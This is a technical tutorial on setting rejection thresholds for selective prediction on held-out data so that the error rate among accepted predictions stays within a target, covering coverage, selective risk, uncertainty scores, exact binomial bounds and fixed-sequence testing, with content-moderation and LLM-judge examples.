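# Choosing Rejection Thresholds on Held-Out Data to Control the Risk of Accepted Predictions

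## Rejection, coverage and the risk of accepted predictions

Selective prediction lets a predictive model give no answer on inputs where its answer is likely to be wrong. It is also called classification with a reject option, or learning with abstention. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest studies. Rejected inputs go to a person, to a slower and more expensive model, or back for further tests. The user hopes for a lower error rate among the remaining answers. The practical problem is to decide how doubtful a prediction must be before the system withholds it.

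In content moderation, for example, a news site may receive more comments than its moderators can read. A classifier gives each comment a probability p of being toxic, and the site acts on most of these verdicts automatically and sends the rest to moderators. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of choosing which comments to send: those with the highest p, or those with p nearest to one half, found by ranking comments on p(1 − p). The second did better across a variety of models and review capacities, in a simulation where the moderators were always right. This makes sense, since a comment with p = 0.98 needs a second opinion less than one with p = 0.55.

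### Scores, thresholds and the ratio

The quantity p(1 − p) is an uncertainty score, which gives each input x a number u(x) that is higher where the prediction is thought to be less reliable. Given a threshold τ, the system accepts the input if u(x) ≤ τ and rejects it otherwise. Many papers instead use a confidence score and accept inputs that score above the threshold, which is the same rule with the sign reversed.

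Two numbers describe how a threshold performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, φ(τ) = P(u(X) ≤ τ). Selective risk is the average loss among the accepted predictions:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{E\big[\,\ell(f(X),Y)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{u(X)\le\tau\}\,\big]}{\varphi(\tau)}$$

Here f(X) is the prediction, Y is the true label, and ℓ is the loss, usually 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The indicator **1**{…} equals 1 for accepted inputs and 0 for rejected ones, so the numerator includes only the loss on accepted inputs. Dividing by coverage gives the average loss per accepted input.

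Selective risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of accepted predictions. Suppose a classifier would misclassify 80 of 1,000 comments if it accepted them all, an error rate of 8%. With a threshold that accepts 700 comments, 14 of them misclassified, the selective risk is 14/700, or 2%. The share of all comments that are both accepted and wrong is 14/1,000, or 1.4%. Now suppose a stricter threshold accepts only 100 comments, but these include 10 of the 14 errors because the classifier assigns high confidence to some kind of sarcasm it misclassifies. Accepted errors fall to 1% of all comments, while the selective risk rises to 10%. A system can always reduce accepted errors as a share of all comments by accepting fewer predictions, reaching zero if it accepts none, but accepting fewer can either raise or lower the selective risk.

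Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the undivided figure the generalized risk. A recent medical paper, *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), reports both the generalized and the selective risk. A patient whose scan the system has accepted needs the selective risk, which is how often accepted diagnoses are wrong. A hospital counting undetected mistakes per thousand patients needs the generalized risk. A user who asks for "at most 2% errors among the answers given" is asking for a limit on the selective risk.

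In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier erred on about 6.5% of images when it answered every time. They then chose a rejection threshold aimed at an error rate of at most 1% on accepted images. On roughly 5,000 test images, the classifier accepted 78.6% and erred on 0.92% of those. Rejecting a little over a fifth of the images therefore reduced the error rate among answers about sevenfold.

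### Three ways to state the goal

Lowering risk usually lowers coverage, so someone has to decide how to trade one against the other. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) sets out three ways to specify this trade-off.

The oldest formulation of rejection, credited to Chow's 1970 paper, assigns a loss to each error and a fixed loss c to each rejection, and the system minimizes the expected total. To do this, it accepts a prediction when the conditional risk r(x), the prediction's expected loss at input x, is below c, and rejects it when r(x) is above c. With a loss of 1 per error and c = 0.1, the system withholds its prediction on every comment where it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

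Penalties can also differ by type of error. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives a moderation system three actions. Leaving a comment up carries a penalty proportional to the probability p that it is toxic, removing it carries a penalty proportional to the probability that it is harmless, and escalating it to a person carries a fixed penalty. With made-up penalties of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.3 for escalating, the expected penalty is 5p for leaving a comment up and 1 − p for removing it. Escalation therefore has the lowest expected penalty when p is between 0.06 and 0.7. This range is not centred on 0.5 because the two errors have different penalties. The thresholds depend on the penalties chosen, and Yadav regards the right threshold in moderation as a contested value judgment that engineering cannot settle.

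The second formulation drops the price and caps the risk. The user names a target risk α, and the system looks for the threshold with the most coverage that respects it:

$$\max_{\tau}\ \varphi(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\tau)\le\alpha$$

The third fixes the coverage at some level φ₀ and asks for the lowest risk:

$$\min_{\tau}\ R(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(\tau)\ge\varphi_0$$

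Fixed coverage suits a site whose moderators can read at most 10% of comments. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this kind of limit when nobody can set a precise penalty for a rejection and the main constraint is how fast people can process rejected inputs. If moderators review 10% of comments and make no mistakes, and the classifier would have been wrong on 40% of those comments, the accuracy of the whole system rises by four percentage points.

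The cap suits the many users who know what error rate is tolerable but cannot say what a rejection costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask the reader to imagine assigning a cost to a car's autopilot disengaging and handing control to the driver. Franc and colleagues point to cases where errors and rejections are measured in different physical units. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, notes that a missed diagnosis may far outweigh the inconvenience of extra tests, but quantifying the difference takes domain knowledge and depends on whose preferences count. A regulator or manager can write down a ceiling such as 2%, and a statistician can check it, though choosing the ceiling still involves an implicit judgment about costs.

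Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations have a solution of the same form, which accepts inputs whose conditional risk is below some cut-off and rejects those above it, perhaps choosing at random for inputs exactly at the cut-off. The formulations differ in where the cut-off falls. With a price on rejection, it equals the price. With a cap of α on selective risk, it is α or higher. Suppose that 600 comments each carry a 1% chance of error, 200 carry 5% and 200 carry 20%, and that the cap is 2%. Accepting the first 800 gives 6 + 10 = 16 expected errors, exactly 2%. The system answers on 200 comments where the risk is two and a half times the cap, because the cap limits only the average risk across accepted comments.

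In practice, r(x) is unknown, so the system uses a score u(x) instead. The theory carries over only to the extent that u ranks inputs in the same order as r. The scores need not be probabilities, and whether a particular score ranks inputs correctly is an open question for each model.

### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold τ moves from its lowest to its highest value. It shows every combination of the two that is possible with a given model and score. The curve can be drawn from n labelled examples by sorting them by increasing uncertainty and computing the error rate among the first k, for each k from 1 to n. This error rate is the selective risk at coverage k/n.

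The curve is useful for comparing scores. On ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, Geifman and El-Yaniv found that at 60% coverage, a score based on the network's highest output gave an error rate of about 10%. A score based on how much the network's output varies when random units are switched off gave an error rate of more than 20%.

To compare many methods at once, researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it. Franc and colleagues interpret this area as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1, though hardly anyone deploying a system picks it that way.

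The area also gives more weight to errors nearer the top of the sorted list. An error at position i adds 1/k to the error rate of every prefix of length k ≥ i, so among 1,000 examples, an error at the top adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error at position 500. Traub and colleagues object that this gives far too much weight to confident failures. They propose the area under the generalized risk instead, which weights the first of these errors twice as much as the second. On five of the six datasets they tested, the change substantially altered the ranking of the 13 scores they compared.

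Whichever area is used, it does not determine where to put τ. A score can also have the smaller area and still be the wrong choice for a particular job. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a rejection policy that wins at coverages of 50–70%, and so gets a favourable area, but loses at 80%. A moderation team that needs 80% coverage should ignore the area. Choosing a point on the curve still needs one of the three requirements above: a price, a cap or a coverage.

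With a cap on risk, choosing a threshold on a given sample is mechanical. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) uses the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose accepted examples reach the required accuracy. It chooses and evaluates the threshold on the same test labels, which is reasonable for comparing methods. Guaranteeing a risk level on new inputs requires more, because a curve drawn from a finite sample only estimates the true one.

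### Two kinds of uncertainty, two simple scores

A classifier can be unsure of a comment for two reasons. The first is that the comment is ambiguous. Kivlichan and colleagues give the example of raters who interpret the same comment or guidelines differently, so whether the comment is labelled toxic or harmless depends on the rater. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and would not be removed by more training data. It is common in moderation. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven.

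A comment may also be clear to a person but contain words that are new to the model. Kivlichan and colleagues mention neologisms and misspellings that did not appear in the training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, and it goes away once the training set contains enough examples of the new slang.

The simplest score comes free with almost any neural classifier. The last layer usually applies the softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, one number per class. The score is one minus the largest of them:

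$$u(x) = 1-\max_{c}\, p_c(x)$$

The score is one minus the largest softmax output, so outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.3. According to Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, this is the most popular technique that works from a trained classifier's output. They tested 18 selective classification methods, many of them far more elaborate, on 44 datasets and found no clear winner. Softmax outputs are often poor probabilities, but Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that rejection only needs them to rank inputs sensibly. The more serious complaint is about the ranking, because Rabanser notes that the score tends to be overconfident on inputs that are ambiguous, hard to classify or unrecognizable, which are the ones a user would most like to reject.

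The other score ignores the predicted probabilities and asks how far the input lies from the training data. The distance is measured in the network's feature space, meaning the list of numbers h(x) that the network computes for an input just before its final layer. From the training data one computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

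$$u(x)=\min_{c}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by its usual spread. For two uncorrelated features, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the score if the feature has standard deviation 10, and 25 if it has standard deviation 1. An input scores high when it is unusual compared with the training set, whatever class the network assigns to it.

Roughly, the softmax score reflects competition between classes, and the distance reflects how unfamiliar the input is. A comment full of new slang may get a confident softmax output and a large distance, while a familiar kind of joke that divides raters may be close to the training data and so get a small distance. However, the two measures match the two kinds of uncertainty only loosely. Yadav tested a commercial classifier on 142,658 comments and found almost no correlation between how close its probability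 was to one half and how much human raters disagreed.

### What held-out data must have in common with new data

Coverage and selective risk are averages over all the inputs the system will ever meet, so the user can't compute them and instead estimates them on a held-out set of labelled examples that weren't used to train the model or build its scores. These estimates are meaningful only if the held-out examples resemble the new inputs. This requirement has two precise versions. Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if every example comes from the same probability distribution and no example affects any other. Data are exchangeable if reordering them in any way leaves their joint probability unchanged. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but not all exchangeable data are i.i.d. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each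 card changes the odds for the next.

Real deployments often violate both conditions. Kivlichan and colleagues designed their benchmark to include such a violation. The classifier is trained on Wikipedia discussion comments from 2004–2015, about 9.6% of them toxic, and then tested on news site comments from 2015–2017, about 2.5% of them toxic. A threshold chosen on held-out Wikipedia comments would, from the start, be applied to comments with different topics, slang and rates of toxicity.

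## What a ranking of held-out scores can and cannot tell

Choosing a threshold means sorting examples by uncertainty score and deciding how far down the list to accept. The training set can be unreliable for this, even though it is large and already labeled, because a model's scores and errors on examples it has learned from can differ greatly from those on new inputs.

### Why training scores mislead

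A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.9 are correct. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, found that neural networks are usually well calibrated on their training data but can be poorly calibrated on new data. They followed one image classifier through training. Early on, its probabilities were about right on both training and test images, although it misclassified more than 20% of the test images. Later it became almost certain of its answers on both sets, which was justified on the training images because it had learned them almost perfectly, but it still made mistakes on the test images. A network that gives every answer a probability close to 1 and gets 10% of them wrong overstates its accuracy by about ten percentage points.

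The size of this gap depends on how much better the model does on its training data than on new data. When Carrell and colleagues supplied fresh images at every pass, the gap stayed close to zero. By contrast, *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) trained small image classifiers with the Muon optimizer, and their calibration error fell almost to zero on the training set but stayed high on the test set.

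This makes the percentiles of training scores unreliable. Suppose moderators can review 20% of comments, and the site sets τ at the 80th percentile of the training scores. Because the network has high confidence on nearly every training comment, that percentile might be as low as 0.02. If 35% of new comments score above 0.02, the moderators receive far more than they can review. According to *Heterogeneous Calibration* (2022), memorization mostly affects the examples that are hardest to classify, which is where a rejection threshold usually falls in the ranking.

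Training error rates are even worse, because a network that has memorized its training set makes almost no errors there, so every threshold appears to meet any target. The same problem occurs in regression. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) notes that overfitting typically makes a model's errors smaller on training points than on unseen ones. Error margins based on the training points are therefore too narrow.

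### Separate data for separate jobs

Training is only one of the jobs that labelled data must do. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, divided the CIFAR-10 images into six sets that do not overlap:

| Job | Images | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | 45,000 | The network's weights |
| Select a version | 2,000 | Which of 40 saved versions to keep |
| Build the distance score | 1,000 | The average features of each class |
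| Fit combined scores and fix candidates | 1,000 | How to weight several scores, and which thresholds to consider |
| Choose the threshold | 1,000 | Which candidate to use |
| Test | 10,000 | How well the finished system does |

Each boundary between data splits in this table prevents a particular mistake. If the same images are used to train the network and compute the class averages, they lie unusually close to those averages, and new images seem abnormally far away by comparison. If the same labels are used to fit a combined score and choose the threshold, the fitting can move the errors in that data towards the uncertain end of the ranking. The error rate among accepted examples then looks lower than it will be on new inputs.

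Choosing between models on the held-out set causes the same problem, even if no model is trained on it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) poses an exercise in which someone takes the one of two finished models with the lower error on the held-out set, then sets its threshold on that same set. The usual guarantee no longer applies, because the chosen model's lower error may be partly due to chance in that sample. In Gogulapati's experiment, the version that did best on the 2,000 selection images scored 93.95% on them and 92.92% on the test set. That difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

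The candidate thresholds also need to be fixed before anyone looks at the labels used to choose between them. Otherwise, people may be tempted to put a threshold just before a cluster of errors, whose position is partly due to chance. For each score, Gogulapati considered only 21 thresholds, set at evenly spaced percentiles of that score on the fitting set. Fixing a short list in advance also makes it possible to correct for the number of thresholds tried.

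Setting aside held-out data is difficult when labels are scarce. Cross-fitting reduces this problem. In *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023) split the training data into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four. They set the threshold at a percentile of the pooled scores and train the final model on all the data. On a census dataset with a target coverage of 85%, this method accepted 85.0% of test examples, against 84.6% for a threshold from an ordinary held-out set. However, the pooled scores come from five models trained on less data than the final model, so the method assumes that the final model's scores have a similar distribution.

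### A coverage threshold needs no labels

The easier task with held-out scores is to fix coverage. To accept 80% of comments, the site sets τ at the 80th percentile of the held-out scores, which Pugnana and colleagues describe as the general practice. Coverage doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right, so the comments need no labels. The site can use thousands of comments from last week, which probably resemble next week's more closely than an old labelled set does.

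The resulting coverage will still differ a little from 80%, because the percentile comes from a sample. Remarkably, the distribution of that difference is known exactly. Write the n held-out scores in increasing order as u₍₁₎, …, u₍ₙ₎ and set the threshold at the k-th smallest. If the scores are i.i.d. and have no ties, then

$$\varphi\big(u_{(k)}\big)\ \sim\ \mathrm{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k)$$

where φ is coverage, as before, and the Beta distribution is a standard family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1.

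The proof replaces each score by its true percentile, meaning the share of all inputs that score no higher. A randomly drawn input is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so the n percentiles are independent draws from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The replacement keeps the scores in the same order, so the coverage of the threshold u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest of n uniform draws, which has the Beta distribution above. The result does not depend on the model, the score or the type of data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives this proof for conformal prediction, a family of methods that use ranked held-out scores to build sets of plausible labels, but the same argument about ranks applies here.

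The mean and variance are

$$\mathrm{E}[\varphi]=\frac{k}{n+1},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[\varphi]=\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}$$

For n = 1,000 and k = 950, the mean is 94.9% and the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends 1,000 examples as a rule of thumb and reports that, at a 90% target, about 96% of the distribution then lies between 88% and 92%. Halving the spread takes roughly four times as many examples.

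Small samples are much less dependable. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, consider n = 30 and k = 28, where the average coverage is just over 90%. A particular threshold has about a 0.15 chance of covering less than 85% and about a 0.04 chance of covering less than 80%. A site that sets its threshold once gets one draw from this distribution and keeps that coverage for as long as it uses the threshold.

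When several inputs have the same score, a threshold has to accept all of them or none. A network may give hundreds of inputs a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1, so coverage moves in jumps and can be well above the intended level. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) treats equal scores as a single block, which also stops anyone from using the labels to put the correct answers first among them.

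### A risk threshold needs labels

The ranking alone does not show how often the accepted predictions are wrong. An excellent classifier and a poor one can produce identical lists of scores. Squaring every positive score, or taking its logarithm, leaves the order unchanged, so the same inputs are accepted at any given coverage. In Lin and Dong's experiments with language models answering questions, a threshold at the median score accepted about half the answers, as intended, but the error rate among those answers exceeded a 15% target in 68% to 93% of random splits of the data, depending on the model and dataset.

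Reading the score as a probability avoids the need for labels when setting a threshold, but it can let through more errors than the user will tolerate. If the user will tolerate 15% errors, this rule accepts every prediction whose stated probability of being right is at least 0.85. For a calibrated model, the rule would be stricter than necessary, since the average accepted prediction would be safer than the least certain one. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports a test of the rule on language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. Over 1,000 random splits, the rule never reached 85% agreement with people on two of the four datasets, and on the other two it did so in at most 36% of splits. Gogulapati's image classifier was also overconfident. On 1,000 images held out from training, its average confidence implied an error rate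 of 1.9%, but the actual rate was 7.6%.

The user also needs labels to notice when a stricter threshold raises the selective risk, as in the earlier example of sarcastic comments. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* reports a real case where agreement with people did not rise steadily as the confidence threshold increased.

Here is an invented sample of 1,000 labeled held-out comments, sorted from the lowest uncertainty score to the highest. It has only seven candidate thresholds to keep the arithmetic short.

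| Comments accepted | Errors so far | Selective risk | Error rate in the latest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 4% |
| 700 | 20 | 2.9% | 8% |
| 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 16% |
| 900 | 63 | 7.0% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 110 | 11.0% | 47% |

This score is useful because errors are concentrated among the comments it ranks low. The classifier errs on 11% of comments overall, but on nearly half of the hundred ranked last. For a target risk of 5%, the naive rule is to choose the loosest threshold whose observed risk is within the target. This rule accepts 800 comments, with 36 errors, or 4.5%. It accepts comments 701 to 800, even though their error rate is 16%, because the target applies only to the average over all accepted comments.

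### Why the naive threshold is optimistic

The observed 4.5% is an estimate based on 36 errors. For a threshold fixed in advance, its standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.045\times 0.955}{800}}\approx 0.0073$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. The distance to the target is only 0.5 points, so a true risk slightly above 5% would be quite compatible with the sample. The coverage of the same threshold has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which is larger, but a site can usually live with accepting 79% of comments instead of 80%. A breach of the risk target is what the whole exercise was meant to prevent.

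Sampling error can make the observed risk either too high or too low. The naive rule adds a bias because it uses the same errors to choose the threshold and to judge it. Suppose the true risk at the fifth threshold is 5.5%. The expected number of errors among 800 accepted comments is then 44, give or take six or seven. About 30% of held-out samples would contain 40 errors or fewer, and the naive rule would treat the threshold as safe in those samples. They would contain about 36 errors on average, the same number as in the table. In the other 70%, the rule would usually fall back to a threshold that accepts 700 comments, losing some coverage. The observed risk at the chosen threshold is always at most 5%, because the rule discards every threshold where it is higher.

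A finer search makes this worse. If the errors between positions 800 and 900 are evenly spread, a rule that checks every position would accept about 818 comments, where the observed risk is almost exactly 5% and no margin remains. The cumulative error rate also fluctuates as it rises, and the rule picks the last position where that rate happens to fall below 5%.

In experiments, the naive rule often misses its target. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) applied it to language models acting as judges, using 500 labelled examples to choose the threshold. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the accepted judgements met the target in 47.5% of 1,000 random splits on a summarization dataset and in 54.4% on chatbot conversations. A system of three judges, with thresholds based on confidence bounds, met it in about 91%. In Lin and Dong's tests, the naive rule exceeded a 15% error target in 61% to 72% of splits,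 but the average excess was modest, with mean error rates between 16.1% and 17.0%. This may be acceptable to a user who can tolerate an occasional error rate of 17%, but not to one who has promised a regulator 15%.

Both papers base these failure rates on the error rate in a finite test sample, so a threshold whose true risk is exactly at the target would fail about half the time.

### Target, bound, true risk and test result

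Gogulapati warns against confusing the target risk, the upper bound and the observed test risk, and distinguishes all three from the true risk in the population. The naive rule goes wrong because it uses the observed risk on the held-out set in place of the true risk.

The target risk α is a requirement, set at 5% in the example, and does not depend on the data. The true population risk R(τ) is the system's error rate over an endless supply of accepted inputs from the same source. Once the threshold is fixed, R(τ) is a single unknown number. All guarantees about thresholds concern this number or its average over possible held-out samples.

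An upper bound is a number calculated from the held-out labels to exceed the true risk with a stated probability. For a single threshold fixed in advance, 36 errors in 800 give an observed rate of 4.5% and an upper bound of about 5.9% at 95% confidence, so the sample does not establish that the true risk is below 5%.

The observed test risk is the error rate among accepted examples in a fresh labelled sample. It estimates the true risk without selection bias, but it still has sampling error. Suppose the target is 5%, the true risk is 4.5%, and the test set contains 400 accepted comments. The observed rate will exceed 5% in about 27% of such test sets. A threshold whose true risk exceeds the target can also pass by chance. In one of Gogulapati's results, the target was 5%, the upper bound was 4.03% and the observed test risk was 2.05%, but none of these is the true risk.

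Tightening the threshold slightly after a disappointing test result means using the test labels to choose the new threshold. A fair estimate of its risk then requires another fresh sample rather than a second test on the same data.

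## Thresholds guaranteed with high probability

The naive rule compares the target risk with an observed error rate. A safer rule compares the target with an upper bound on the true risk, and accepts a threshold only if the bound is within the target. Done properly, this gives a high-probability guarantee. If τ̂ is the threshold that the method picks from the held-out set, then

$$P\big(R(\hat\tau)\le\alpha\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

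The probability is over the draw of the held-out set. With δ = 0.05, a site that repeated the procedure on 100 fresh held-out sets would expect to get an unsafe threshold at most five times, and it wouldn't know which thresholds were unsafe. If the method finds no acceptable threshold, the system rejects every input, which still satisfies the guarantee.

### An exact bound for one threshold

If a threshold is fixed before anyone sees the held-out labels, each held-out example is rejected with probability 1 − φ, accepted and right with probability φ(1 − R), or accepted and wrong with probability φR. If the examples are i.i.d. and m of them are accepted, each of those m is wrong with probability R, independently of the others, so the number of errors has a Binomial(m, R) distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou,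 2026) gives this derivation for question-answering language models. The paper states the result for exchangeable data, but its proof uses independence.

Suppose k of the m accepted examples are errors. The exact upper bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the value of b that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk were b. It falls as b rises, so the solution is the largest risk at which this probability is still at least δ. This bound, written U_δ(k, m), is below the true risk only when k is so small that, at the true risk, k or fewer errors had probability less than δ. Counts that small occur with probability less than δ, so the bound fails with probability less than δ. Software can compute it as the 1 − δ quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m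 − k.

With no errors at all, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ. To certify a target α from an error-free sample, the site needs

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

accepted examples. At δ = 0.05 that means 59 for a 5% target, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly 3/α. A single error raises the first of these numbers from 59 to 93. The formula counts only accepted examples, so a system that accepts a fifth of its inputs needs about five times as many labels.

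Simpler formulas exist, but they can give much looser bounds. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/2m) to the observed error rate, however low that rate is. For 20 errors among 700 accepted comments, it gives 7.5%, while the exact bound is 4.1%. Hoeffding's bound cannot certify a 5% target at any of the seven thresholds in the running sample of 1,000 comments. Zhou and Wang (2026) compared the two bounds in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, using simulated detectors with 200 held-out examples. Hoeffding's bound certified nothing in eight of nine settings, including two where the exact bound allowed the detector to answer on about half its inputs. The exact bound requires a loss of either 0 or 1. A bound based on betting arguments also covers graded losses, and it was almost as tight in Zhou and Wang's tests, which used only losses of 0 or 1.

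### Searching over several thresholds

The exact bound has 95% confidence for a threshold chosen without using the labels. The running sample has seven candidate thresholds, and the site wants the loosest one that passes. Each unsafe candidate has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and searching for the loosest pass makes the site more likely to pick one that did. The chance that at least one of the seven bounds fails could be as high as 35%. It is probably much lower because the accepted sets are nested, so a sample that happens to have few errors among the first 800 comments tends to have few among the first 900. How much lower depends on the true risks, which are unknown.

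The Bonferroni correction covers the worst case by dividing δ by the number of candidates. Each of the seven bounds then fails with probability at most 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.05. If all seven hold, the site can pick any threshold whose bound is 5% or less.

| Comments accepted | Errors | Bound with δ/7 | Bound with full δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
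| 400 | 4 | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 600 | 12 | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 700 | 20 | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| 800 | 36 | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| 900 | 63 | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 110 | 13.6% | 12.8% |

Accepting 700 comments passes the corrected test, with a bound of 4.8%, but accepting 800 fails, with a bound of 6.6%. The certified threshold's coverage is therefore about ten percentage points lower than that of the naive choice. The threshold passes narrowly, because the test allows 21 errors among the 700 accepted comments and the sample has 20.

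These thresholds come from ranks in the sample rather than being fixed in advance. This matters little because the ranks depend on the scores and not on the labels. If the site excludes from the count the one comment exactly at the threshold, the binomial argument is exact again, and the bounds hardly change.

The correction reduces acceptance much more when the list of candidates is long. Zhou and Wang treated all 200 held-out scores as candidates, so they divided their δ of 0.1 by 200. Certifying a 5% target with the exact bound then requires at least 149 accepted examples, even with no errors. In simulated data with an overall error rate of 10%, the certified method accepted on average only 0.8% of inputs at the 5% target. The naive rule accepted 84.7%, but its test error exceeded the target in 49% of trials, and in about 70% of trials when the overall error rate was higher. At a 10% target,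 the certified method accepted 54.5%.

The correction is also stricter than necessary. On real detector scores, with new data from the same source, the certified methods exceeded their targets in 2 of 3,000 runs, while a failure rate of δ would have meant 300. Some of the 3,000 runs accepted nothing and so could not exceed their targets, but the gap suggests that a better method could accept more.

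### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The site lists the thresholds in an order chosen without the held-out labels, normally from strictest to loosest. It tests each one at the full δ, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last threshold that passed. In the running sample, the thresholds that accept 200, 400, 600 and 700 comments pass, with the bounds shown in the last column of the table. The next threshold has a bound of 5.9% and fails, so the site keeps the one that accepts 700 comments and does not test the last two candidates.

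Running five tests at 5% each keeps the overall chance of accepting an unsafe threshold at or below 5%. Consider the first threshold in the list whose true risk exceeds the target. Its position depends on the true risks, so it is fixed before anyone draws the sample. The procedure must pass this threshold before it can reach any other unsafe one, and it does so with probability at most δ. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (2026) uses a related argument for nested rules whose true risk changes steadily in one direction, where choosing an invalid rule implies that the bound failed at a single fixed crossing point.

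The guarantee from fixed-sequence testing holds even if the risk does not rise steadily as the threshold loosens. If the risk goes above the target and then falls back below it, the procedure will probably stop while the risk is too high and miss some safe, looser thresholds, which reduces coverage.

Fixed-sequence testing and Bonferroni choose the same threshold in the running sample, but fixed-sequence testing allows more errors. With 700 comments accepted it allows 25 errors, compared with 21 for Bonferroni, and with 800 it allows 29, compared with 25. If the true risk at the 700-comment threshold is 2.9%, the rate observed, fixed-sequence testing would certify that threshold or a looser one in almost nine out of ten new samples of the same size, compared with about two out of three for Bonferroni.

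The site has certified only that the risk is at most 5%, so it should not report 4.1% as the certified risk. The 4.1% bound would have 95% confidence if the site had chosen this threshold before seeing the labels, but it used them to make the choice.

The order of the thresholds also matters. A threshold that accepts only 50 comments has an upper bound of 5.8%, even if all 50 are correct. If the site tests that threshold first, it fails and ends up with no threshold, however good the later ones are. The list should start at a threshold strict enough to be safe but loose enough to accept a useful number of examples.

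The three-judge system in *Trust or Escalate* uses this method. It tests confidence thresholds from 0.999 downwards, with δ = 0.1 and a target of 90% agreement with people, and passes hard cases from cheaper models to more expensive ones. On summaries, it decided 55.7% of comparisons. With the naive rule, the most expensive judge alone decided 57.7% but met the target only about half as often. The two systems differ in more than the threshold rule, so the comparison is loose, but the guarantee does not seem to have reduced coverage much here.

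Fixed-sequence testing must stop at the first failure for its guarantee to hold, but this step is easy to leave out. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with a Bonferroni correction over a fixed list, then switch to fixed-sequence testing for the implementation. Their pseudocode, however, tests every held-out score at the full δ and keeps the loosest threshold that passes, even if an earlier one failed. Neither method's proof covers this uncorrected search. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) also scans many thresholds with uncorrected bounds, but expressly disclaims any finite-sample guarantee for the result.

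In most of Dong and Shinnou's experiments, the average error rate stayed within the target anyway. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the model Qwen2.5-7B got 21.2% of the questions wrong when it answered all of them. With a 10% target, it answered 76.6% of them and got 9.2% of those wrong, averaged over 100 random splits. With a 5% target, it answered 57.2% and got 4.3% of those wrong.

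With a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold at the 5% target, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5%, above the target. A valid method could still give this result, because the failure probability δ limits how often an unsafe threshold is chosen across all held-out samples, including those that yield no threshold. When a method rarely finds a threshold, the few samples where it does may be mostly ones where the held-out error was low by chance. A user who gets a threshold after many failures on similar data therefore has reason to be suspicious of it.

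### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

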